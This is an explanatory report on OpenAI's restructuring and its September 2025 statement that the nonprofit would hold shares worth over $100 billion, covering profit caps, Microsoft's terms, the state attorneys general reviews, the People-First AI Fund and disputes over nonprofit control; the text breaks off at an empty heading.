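# OpenAI's September 2025 statement that its nonprofit would hold equity worth over $100 billion

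## What the nonprofit held before September 2025

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a charity and is still controlled by one, the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc., which took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. On 11 September 2025 the chair of its board, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the company and also receive shares in it, which OpenAI valued at more than $100 billion. In exchange, the nonprofit was to give up its existing claim on OpenAI's future profits, so whether $100 billion was a good price depends on what the nonprofit held before.

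### The charity and its subsidiary

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015 as a research laboratory. Its legal purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", and the founders agreed that it would serve no one's private gain. The fullest account of these years comes from a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, who heard the suit that Musk brought in 2024 over OpenAI's turn to profit. (Musk lost: Fortune (2026) reported in May that the jury had dismissed his claims as untimely.)

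A charity of this kind has no owners or shareholders, according to Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, so it cannot raise money by selling shares in itself. OpenAI relied on donations. According to OpenAI (2024), these came to $137 million in cash, plus computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2017 the founders began to worry that donations would never pay for the computing power they expected to need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

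On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary called OpenAI LP. The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed into the subsidiary. From then on, it had little of its own except two rights over the subsidiary, control and a claim on profits. Control is the power to decide who runs a company and to what end. A claim on profits, like an equity stake, is a right to part of the money. The two are easy to confuse because both can be described as "owning" OpenAI, but it is possible to have one without the other.

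The nonprofit had strong control on paper. As general partner of OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, it had the authority to manage the business, while investors and employees were limited partners. OpenAI (2019) said that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership, and that those directors could not vote where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors had to sign papers accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI Global, LLC later replaced the partnership and kept the same priority. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the restructuring, has published the clause of the new company's operating agreement under which the company's duties to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

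In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control to fire Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He returned within days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, later testified that this offer made the staff's threat to leave en masse more credible and "changed the calculus" for the board. Most of the directors who had fired Altman then left. The board had legal control of OpenAI, but could not use it against the wishes of the staff and Microsoft, which supplied the computers.

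### The profit caps

Investors and employees held rights to the subsidiary's profits, rather than ordinary shares, up to a limit that each had negotiated in advance. Anything above the limits belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI called the arrangement a "capped-profit" company. TechCrunch illustrated it at the time with a $10 million investment capped at 100 times, or $1 billion. If that investment earned $1.5 billion, the investor would collect $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

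Many accounts give 100 times as the general rule, among them Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. In fact it applied to the first round of investors, which included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. That round raised a little over $100 million, so its caps came to a little over $10 billion. Microsoft was not part of it, as OpenAI told Fortune (2019) when Microsoft made its own first investment that July. Microsoft negotiated lower multiples, which Gonzalez Rogers set out from the contracts:

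| Investment | Amount | Most the investor could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2019 | over $100 million | over $10 billion | 100 |
| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft, March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The fall from 20 to 6 fits Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was "single digits now", recorded in the web post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The yearly rise in the last row had the opposite effect. Four rises of 20% would turn $60 billion into about $124 billion, and the increase would come out of what might otherwise have reached the nonprofit.

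OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion in capped shares under the 2023 agreement before the nonprofit's larger claim began, according to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported his figures in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Microsoft's three caps made up $92 billion of the total. The nonprofit also had a capped share, worth up to $6.08 billion, in return for intellectual property valued at $60.8 million in the agreement. That cap was 100 times the property's value, the same multiple as in the first round, but only 2.2% of the total. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution could really have been worth fifteen times the nonprofit's.

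Schizer was a witness for one side, but other figures support his total. OpenAI's own corporate witness had put the cap "north of $250 billion", and the financial columnist Matt Levine arrived at about $272 billion, an estimate the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

The nonprofit's claim therefore resembled a financial option, worth little if OpenAI was merely successful and an enormous amount if it grew much larger. If OpenAI paid out $275 billion over its whole life, the nonprofit would receive about $6 billion, and investors and employees would receive the rest. At $300 billion, the nonprofit would receive about $31 billion, which is the same $6 billion plus the $25 billion above the caps. At $1 trillion, it would receive about $731 billion, or nearly three quarters of the total. These sums leave out the 20% annual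 rises in the caps, which would raise the $275 billion threshold each year.

OpenAI capped returns to investors and staff with very large profits in mind. In 2019 it said that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe them. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by the journalist Garrison Lovely, based on assumptions by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, about what AGI would be worth and how much of that value OpenAI would capture. On those assumptions, the company would be worth $30.9 trillion, with less than 1% going to Microsoft and nearly all of it to the nonprofit. That figure should not be treated as a forecast, but a valuation of the nonprofit's claim should give such outcomes some weight, because OpenAI created the caps for them.

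### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

The caps denied investors the very largest gains, and the arrangement was unlike anything else they bought. OpenAI's executives had thought about changing it well before the public knew. In February 2022, Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft. One of its aims was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". The private benefit risk comes from US charity law, under which an organization can endanger its tax exemption if it serves the financial interests of private people.

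On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of others whom the business affects. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for some of the shares, at a "fair valuation" by independent financial advisors, and would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued mainly that rival companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and that the investors it needed at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

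The plan contained no figure for the nonprofit's shares. Transformer cited reports of a stake worth around $37.5 billion. Under its old claim, the nonprofit would have received somewhat less than that from total payouts of $300 billion and many times more from $1 trillion. Under the plan, the nonprofit would also have lost control in exchange for the shares.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

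An ordinary company's shareholders can sue if it sells something too cheaply, but a charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help are usually too many and too scattered to defend their interests in court. American law gives that job mainly to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer.

The attorneys general of two states could claim authority over the nonprofit. OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news that OpenAI meant to convert, more than two months before the company published its plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises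 charitable assets held in his state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Until 1964, only the attorney general could sue in California to enforce a charitable trust, which is property that someone has given for a charitable purpose. That year the California Supreme Court allowed others with a "special interest" in the trust, such as its trustees, to sue. Gonzalez Rogers relied on that line of cases when she allowed Musk to sue as a donor.

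Either official could have gone to court to stop the restructuring without waiting for a donor to complain, so critics took their case to both offices. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* called Jennings and Bonta the "primary regulators of OpenAI" and warned that the restructuring would end their power to protect its charitable purpose. In October 2025, both officials allowed a revised restructuring to go ahead on conditions.

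### Musk's bid, SoftBank's condition and the reversal of May 2025

On 10 February 2025, Musk's lawyer announced that an investor group led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for all the nonprofit's assets. The letter of intent, which Fortune (2025) published, specified an all-cash payment. Altman publicly rejected the offer the same day. In a court filing that April, OpenAI (2025) called the offer a sham. OpenAI also denied that it was "converting" from a nonprofit, arguing that the nonprofit would continue to exist and be among the best-resourced in history.

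Musk ran a competing AI company, xAI, and had a reason to make OpenAI's restructuring more expensive, so his offer is poor evidence of what the assets were worth. It was also for everything the nonprofit had, including control. Even so, it made the board's position harder, because a charity's directors would now have to explain to two attorneys general why they were giving up control for shares worth perhaps $37.5 billion when Musk had publicly offered more than two and a half times as much.

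OpenAI also faced pressure from an investor. On 31 March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, with $10 billion due in April and up to $30 billion to follow. The second payment would fall to $10 billion, and the total to $20 billion, unless OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 or, in some circumstances, early 2026. A waterfall is the order in which a company's payouts reach the different claimants, and recapitalizing it meant replacing the capped claims with shares. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out these terms. The condition concerns how OpenAI divides its money and does not mention who appoints its directors.

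On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a compromise in which the for-profit arm would still become a PBC with ordinary shares, but the nonprofit would keep control of it. Taylor wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice described its own part more bluntly, as "engagement and prompting".

OpenAI planned to remove the caps. Altman wrote in a letter to employees that they had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. His argument has some force, because a company with close rivals is less likely to earn the trillions that would have made the nonprofit's claim most valuable. But the argument also supports putting a lower price on that claim, and it came from the side that wanted to replace it. "This is not a sale,"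 Altman wrote, "but a change of structure to something simpler." The nonprofit was at least making an exchange, since it would give up its sole claim to whatever OpenAI earned above the caps and share those earnings with all the other shareholders in proportion to their holdings.

Altman promised that in return the nonprofit would become "a big shareholder", with a stake that independent financial advisors would support, and that its resources would grow with the company. He gave no percentage or dollar amount, and OpenAI did not publish one for another four months.

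## The statement of 11 September 2025 and its $100 billion figure

OpenAI first gave a value for the nonprofit's stake in a post on its website, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025). Taylor wrote that the nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC as well as control it, and that this stake "would exceed $100 billion". The $100 billion figure was slightly more than Musk's bid of $97.4 billion.

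Much of the post is conditional. Taylor wrote that the stake "would" exceed $100 billion and that the recapitalization "would" help OpenAI raise money, because neither could happen until OpenAI had a contract with Microsoft and the two attorneys general had finished their reviews. He used "will" to say that the nonprofit would remain a nonprofit and to describe what the PBC's charter would contain. The only new steps he reported as already taken were the Microsoft memorandum and a call for grant applications.

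### Taylor's claims

The statement repeated OpenAI's May decision that the nonprofit would remain in control. Taylor described the nonprofit as "holding the authority that guides our future," but his post did not explain how it would hold that authority. The Associated Press (2025) reported that it was unclear whether $100 billion of shares amounted to a controlling stake. Votes usually come with shares, but the nonprofit's control was to rest on a special class of shares with the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors, whatever the size of its equity stake.

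Besides the stake, Taylor promised that the recapitalization would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required. Investors had already made roughly $19 billion conditional on the recapitalization, and part of that might turn from equity into debt if OpenAI missed the year-end deadline, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unveils Financial Details of Restructuring Plan, New Deal With Microsoft* (2025). Altman had told reporters in May that SoftBank was ready to invest its full $30 billion even with the nonprofit still in charge, according to Bass and Ghaffary's *Microsoft is key holdout for OpenAI restructuring plan*.

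Taylor also wrote that "as OpenAI's PBC grows, so will the nonprofit's resources". This is true only of some kinds of growth. Suppose the nonprofit owns $100 billion of shares in a company worth $500 billion, which is 20%. If the company sells $100 billion of new shares at the same price, it is worth $600 billion, but the nonprofit still has $100 billion and now owns 16.7%. The nonprofit gets richer when the share price rises, which need not happen when a company grows by raising money.

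Taylor promised that the PBC's charter and governance would establish that "safety decisions must always be guided by this mission" (ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity). This would add to a PBC's ordinary duty to balance interests. But it was narrower than the rule in the old operating agreement, because it covered only safety decisions, and its wording was weaker, with "guided by" in place of "take precedence over". Taylor did not say who would decide what counts as a safety decision. Releasing a model early to beat a rival, for example, could be classed as either a commercial or a safety decision.

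The sentence was probably meant partly for the attorneys general. Taylor said OpenAI was continuing to work with them. The week before, Bonta and Jennings had met OpenAI's lawyers and then written to the company about ChatGPT's safety. Bonta said they wanted the nonprofit's safety mission to remain "front and center".

### Why Microsoft had to agree

OpenAI and Microsoft published a three-sentence joint statement the same day. They said they had signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding for the next phase of their partnership, were working on the terms of a definitive agreement, and remained focused on good AI tools and safety. The statement does not mention the nonprofit or any shares, and both companies declined to reveal the terms, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Microsoft reach tentative deal to revise partnership* (2025). The public learned only from Taylor's post that the memorandum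 dealt with the nonprofit's stake. Either company could still have withdrawn, and the columnist Parmy Olson (2025) called the result "an agreement about an agreement" in *OpenAI's $100 Billion Pivot Blurs Its Mission More*.

OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to the new structure, under which Microsoft would have to exchange its capped claims for shares. Bass and Ghaffary reported in May that only OpenAI insiders, Microsoft and other early investors had a direct say in approving the restructuring. The only investor OpenAI was negotiating with was Microsoft, which had invested $13.75 billion and was the biggest holdout.

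Microsoft also had commercial rights to protect. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that access to OpenAI's technology had been central to its willingness to invest. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that Microsoft had obtained, over three investments, an "exclusive" license to develop commercial products from that technology, though OpenAI kept the same right. The license covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived, so the board could cut Microsoft off from the most valuable systems.

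Axios's sources said that Microsoft wanted to secure its access, while OpenAI wanted to restructure and buy computing power from other suppliers. The talks went badly for months. The Decoder's *OpenAI's restructuring stalls* cites a Financial Times report from that summer that OpenAI expected the restructuring to be delayed until the following year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had considered asking antitrust regulators to help it break the contract. The memorandum mattered because it suggested that this obstacle to the restructuring was nearly gone, though the binding agreement, in which Microsoft supported the recapitalization, did not follow until 28 October.

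### What Taylor left out

Taylor did not say what percentage the stake represented, how OpenAI had valued it or as of what date, or when the nonprofit would receive it. In its December 2024 plan, OpenAI had promised a valuation by independent financial advisors. In May 2025 it still had to carry out a fair market valuation and was asking the attorneys general for input. The post does not mention advisors or a finished valuation.

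The value also depended on unpublished terms between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft was receiving just under 20% of OpenAI's revenue. The Information reported that OpenAI had told some investors this would fall to around 8% by 2030, leaving the company with more than $50 billion in extra revenue. Such a cut would make every share in OpenAI more valuable, including the nonprofit's. But it was unclear whether the memorandum included the cut, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft to hold a third of OpenAI*, which relayed the report. The agreement the companies announced in October kept the revenue share and spread the payments over a longer period.

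Taylor also did not say whether the nonprofit could sell its shares, and he set no schedule for giving. The two omissions are connected because the nonprofit could fund grants from its shares only by selling them, borrowing against them or receiving dividends, and OpenAI had yet to make a profit from which it could pay dividends. If the nonprofit had to hold its shares for ten years, it could be one of the richest charities in the world and still have little to give away.

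### Where the figure came from

Two valuations of OpenAI were in use in 2025, and $100 billion would be a different share of the company under each. The last column applies the 30% stake that the Wall Street Journal reported for the nonprofit that September.

| Value of OpenAI | Source of the price | $100 billion as a share | Value of a 30% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | SoftBank-led funding round, spring 2025 | 33.3% | $90 billion |
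| $500 billion | Employee share sale, autumn 2025 | 20% | $150 billion |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI realignment to give non-profit over US$100 billion stake* put the stake at roughly 20%, using the $500 billion valuation and provided the share sale went through. Its source called $100 billion a minimum that could rise, which helps to reconcile Taylor's figure with the Journal's 30%. A 30% stake would be worth $90 billion at the $300 billion valuation, less than the minimum Taylor announced, but $150 billion at the $500 billion valuation. The nonprofit's final stake, in October, was about 26%.

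The $300 billion price came from a funding round, in which a company issues new shares and keeps the money. The $500 billion price came from a secondary sale, in which existing holders sell their shares and the company receives nothing. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported the planned sale in August. Both prices were in use then, as OpenAI was still raising money at $300 billion and SoftBank had recently bought $1 billion of employees' shares at that valuation, in a deal whose negotiations had started earlier.

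The share sale valuing OpenAI at $500 billion had not closed when Taylor published his post. On 2 October, Ghaffary reported in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (2025) that the sale was complete. Current and former employees had sold about $6.6 billion of stock, well short of the $10 billion or more that OpenAI had allowed. Ghaffary's source suggested that employees kept their shares because they had confidence in the company. The shortfall could also mean that buyers wanted no more stock at that price.

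The sale is good evidence that professional investors would buy $6.6 billion of OpenAI shares at a $500 billion valuation, but weaker evidence that the whole company was worth that much. The valuation applies the price of the shares sold to all the others, and only about 1.3% of the company changed hands. The nonprofit's $100 billion block would be about fifteen times the size of the sale, and nobody had tested whether there were buyers for that many unlisted shares. A seller of so large a block would normally have to accept a discount. Three of the buyers, Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer, were also existing backers, so a high price raised the paper value of what they already owned. Because the PBC did not yet exist, all the buyers were paying for interests in the old company, at a price that presumably reflected some hope that the restructuring would succeed.

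### What it implied for Microsoft

The Journal reported that Microsoft would also get 30%, which would have left 40% for employees and other investors. The Information put Microsoft's share at one third. At the $500 billion valuation, Microsoft's stake would have been worth $150 billion by the first report and about $167 billion by the second. Microsoft had invested roughly $14 billion.

*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025), OpenAI's October announcement, valued Microsoft's stake of about 27% at approximately $135 billion. This implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company, so OpenAI was by then using the price from the employee sale. Without the recent funding rounds, Microsoft's share was 32.5%. The September reports may therefore have been roughly right about how the company was divided before all of the newest investors were counted. Counting them could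 also explain why the nonprofit ended up with less than 30%.

The $100 billion figure measures the value of the nonprofit's shares, not Microsoft's future spending. It is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power and capital Microsoft would provide under the deal, though GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, took it as a sign of that. The large commitment in October came from OpenAI, which contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

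### The $50 million fund and the Nonprofit Commission

In the post, Taylor named one specific use of money, a $50 million grant initiative for nonprofit and community organizations. OpenAI had announced the initiative in July and opened applications on 8 September, three days before the post, so it did not depend on the recapitalization. Taylor presented it as "just the beginning" of what the stake would make possible.

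The initiative, called the People-First AI Fund, grew out of a commission that OpenAI convened in April 2025 to advise on its philanthropy. Its members were the labor organizer Dolores Huerta, the former media executive Monica Lozano, Robert Ross of the California Endowment, the political and financial advisor Jack Oliver and the convener, Daniel Zingale, who had advised three California governors. Over three months they consulted more than 500 people and 100 organizations. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) urged the nonprofit to spend on closing economic gaps, to treat understanding of AI as a civic skill and to give communities more say over grants. It also called for a "substantial" emergency fund for struggling community groups but did not name a sum.

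On the restructuring itself, the commission asked for a fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets, guaranteed funding from the for-profit arm and strong rules on conflicts of interest. These recommendations were not binding. OpenAI's board thanked the commission for "valuable input" but did not commit to any particular recommendation.

The fund had three areas. "AI literacy and public understanding" covered education and media projects that help people understand and use AI. "Community innovation" was for groups that involve local people in deciding how to use AI in places such as schools, libraries and clinics. "Economic opportunity" included job training, tools for caregivers and local businesses, and cooperatives. Recipients could spend the grants as they saw fit, and applicants did not need to be using AI already.

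OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) set tighter eligibility rules. Applicants had to be public charities based and mainly working in the United States, with annual budgets under $10 million and preferably over $500,000. They could not pass the money on to other groups. On 10 September OpenAI added that all proposed work must focus on the United States and that it would not consider centers or departments inside larger institutions. These rules are sensible for a program aimed at small charities, with grants planned for distribution by the end of the year. They also limited the first grants to one country, although the nonprofit's mission refers to all of humanity.

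The $50 million fund equals 0.05% of $100 billion. At $50 million a year, the nonprofit would need 2,000 years to give away the value of its stake, even if the shares never rose. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI called the fund an early step, and it began before the nonprofit had any of the shares. Still, people could infer little from the fund about what the nonprofit would do with the other 99.95%.

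Safety research was not among the three areas. In his post, Taylor treats safety as a matter for the PBC's charter, the attorneys general and OpenAI's work on its own products. The commission had recommended that the nonprofit "fund independent safety research" and pay outside groups to test AI systems for dangerous failures. University laboratories doing such work could not apply to the People-First AI Fund because they are part of larger institutions. A small independent charity could meet the size limit, but would have had to present its research as work on AI literacy, community innovation or economic opportunity.

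## Objections and the state reviews, September to October 2025

On 12 September, the day after Taylor's post, the consumer group Public Citizen urged Bonta and Jennings to reject the plan "categorically". In the group's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, co-president Robert Weissman argued that the nonprofit did not really control OpenAI, that independent charities should get the money, and that even $100 billion might be too little. The attorneys general partly addressed his objection about control. They left the shares with the nonprofit, and critics still dispute whether it received enough.

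### What the attorneys general did

On 5 September, before Taylor had published any figure, Bonta and Jennings sent OpenAI a joint letter about ChatGPT. They cited the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian after long conversations with the chatbot, and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They said OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. That mission gave them more say over how a chatbot behaves than charity law would normally give state officials.

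*Too Much Chatter* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) noted that the letter also contained a reminder that the recapitalization was "subject to review". Miller (2025), in *OpenAI approval for transition to for-profit hinges on safety, US states warn*, took this to mean that poor safety could jeopardize the restructuring. Bonta's tone had softened by 23 September, when he said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by steps OpenAI had taken, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

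According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings wanted OpenAI's safety mission to come before the PBC's financial interests. She also wanted the nonprofit to keep control and to be treated fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal.

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed their agreement on 27 October, about two weeks after OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization. Neither official endorsed the deal. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta agreed not to object as long as OpenAI had disclosed all material facts and nothing important changed, and reserved all his rights. Senior PBC staff must meet his office every quarter, members of a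 nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year, and the PBC must publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission.

The memorandum's first term keeps both headquarters in California. According to Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave the state if it did not get its way. Altman said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. Lovely thinks the decision was partly political, because both attorneys general are elected. The headquarters term shows that jobs and taxes were part of the negotiation, but it does not show that they determined the outcome.

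### Whether the nonprofit controls the company

Weissman called the nonprofit "little more than a rubber stamp" for the business. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that regulating AI was "essential", but by 2025 OpenAI was asking the federal government to override state AI laws, including any that California and Delaware might pass. In January 2025 the nonprofit's board had added Adebayo Ogunlesi, a senior managing director at the investment firm BlackRock, and Taylor had praised his skill in "complex and dynamic commercial landscapes". OpenAI's venture arm reportedly planned to invest in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman was helping to found, although Weissman conceded that the details were murky. He also accused OpenAI of rushing out risky products, such as chatbots that seem human enough for young users to depend on them.

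These examples are consistent with a captured board, but also with one that sincerely agreed with its managers. Ogunlesi's appointment is weak evidence of capture, since any board overseeing a company this size needs someone who understands finance. Weissman's objection in October is harder to answer. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI could point to the board's decision in May to keep control, but the board made that decision after pressure from both attorneys general.

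Weissman also argued that weak control could be worse than none. Ordinary shareholders can pressure managers who perform badly. At OpenAI, shareholders would rank below a nonprofit that could appoint the directors and would probably also be the largest shareholder. If the nonprofit always sided with management, nobody could hold management to account. In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, he predicted that the nonprofit would leave its powers "dormant".

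The conditions that the states obtained are the best reply. Only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or create other shares that vote on directors. On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This requirement is much stronger than Taylor's promise that the mission would "guide" safety decisions.

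The conditions also protect the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. The PBC must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a model's release even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may observe PBC board meetings but may not be a PBC director. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. The committee's power is also easier to use than the one that failed in November 2023, because delaying a model is unlikely to make nearly all the staff threaten to resign.

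The most careful outside reading of the terms is Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The campaign group had opposed the restructuring, and it judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a "significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's old power to manage the whole business. It found several gaps:

- **Overlapping boards.** In October 2025 the two boards had the same members except for Kolter. Within a year, one more director had to serve on the nonprofit's board alone. The power to fire PBC directors means little if the people who hold it would be firing themselves.
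- **Removal by shareholders.** A two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove PBC directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit's 26% of the shares is a good defense for now. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their votes to reach two thirds.
- **Undefined safety powers.** The committee's authority comes partly from a board document of September 2024 that OpenAI had not published, and the agreements do not say exactly what counts as a safety issue.

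Without a definition, it is unclear which of Weissman's examples count as safety issues. The design of a chatbot for teenagers plausibly does, so directors would have to consider only the mission when deciding it. Lobbying against state laws and investing in Altman's other companies probably do not, so directors could still weigh shareholders' interests in those decisions.

The memorandum requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but it lets the board decide who qualifies. Lovely cited a watchdog project that had documented potential conflicts for three directors, Taylor, Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, whose businesses buy from OpenAI or could gain from its growth. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, was more hopeful. He told Lovely that the nonprofit's directors still owe a legal duty to the mission, so the attorneys general can act against them if they neglect it.

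The nonprofit can also give up its control, which depends on its Class N shares. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's board decides whether to relinquish them. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens the shares. Bonta may hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense, but he has no veto, so he would have three weeks to persuade the board or go to court.

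### Who should receive the shares

Weissman wanted the states to dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets to new charities. If they would not, he asked them to at least send the $100 billion elsewhere. He expected the nonprofit to act as a "corporate foundation", a charity that a company sets up partly to serve its own interests, as he also argued in Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s Nonprofit Should Not Be Allowed to Receive $100B Stake*. In January 2025, he had described OpenAI's plan in Marketplace's *With OpenAI seeking profits, activist seeks payback to the public* (2025) as "basically" the company "paying themselves".

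His reasoning was partly about bargaining. A seller normally tries to get a high price, but Altman was both chief executive of the buyer and a director of the seller. Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* argued in December 2024 that Altman could not solve this by stepping out of the talks, because the other directors were too close to him, and that an outside valuer would not help either if OpenAI was paying.

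After Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, the state required it to pay more than $3.2 billion to independent health foundations, according to Public Citizen (2024). EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups that the San Francisco Foundation helps lead, relied on the same precedent. In April 2025 it petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets and transfer them to independent organizations. After Taylor's post, community advocates and leading philanthropies urged both states to reject the new plan, the San Francisco Examiner reported on 24 September in *Why advocates say OpenAI’s $100B nonprofit plan is a bad deal* (2025).

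Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, said the coalition did not oppose every conversion of a nonprofit, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. In a statement quoted in the foundation's *News Round-Up*, he objected that the May compromise had not addressed "the independence from profit-seeking of the OpenAI nonprofit". Giving the nonprofit more money would not make it more independent if its board stayed the same.

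OpenAI had answered the petition on 15 May in a 13-page letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). Its lawyers said Blue Cross was a poor comparison because OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting into anything, and because California had acted in the health cases under a law specific to health facilities. They said that the nonprofit's main assets were its stakes in the for-profit arm, and that nobody had diverted them to private use. They compared OpenAI to the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that controls the company behind the Firefox browser. They saw no reason to give the nonprofit's money to someone else if it was keeping its assets and control.

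The California memorandum requires the PBC to provide, without charge, the staff, research, AI models and other services that the nonprofit reasonably needs. An independent charity would probably not get this support. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, and the PBC cannot end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. The support could be very valuable to a charity that wants to use AI in medical research, but it would also make the charity more dependent on the company, as Weissman feared.

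I think the better argument for a separate recipient concerns safety.

The nonprofit's committee is supposed to halt a dangerous release whatever it costs, yet a halt that cut OpenAI's share price by 10% would cost the nonprofit about $13 billion. Not For Private Gain raised a similar worry that the nonprofit's warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the price rises at least tenfold, rewards speed. If one charity held the shares and another held control, the people deciding on safety would not be risking their own charity's money. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, OpenAI sees combining the shares and control as an advantage because the nonprofit's giving can grow with the company's success.

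Both sides also questioned each other's motives. Some coalition members were themselves charities or grantmakers, and the coalition petitioned for money to go to "new or existing" charities, so they had some interest in the outcome. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the petition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall" and accused powerful detractors, including Musk, of sponsoring a "false narrative". The Chronicle reported that OpenAI later subpoenaed nonprofit critics as part of litigation. The lawyers' suspicion of Musk in their letter suggests a motive for the subpoenas, but is not evidence that he was behind the groups that received them.

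### Whether the stake was large enough

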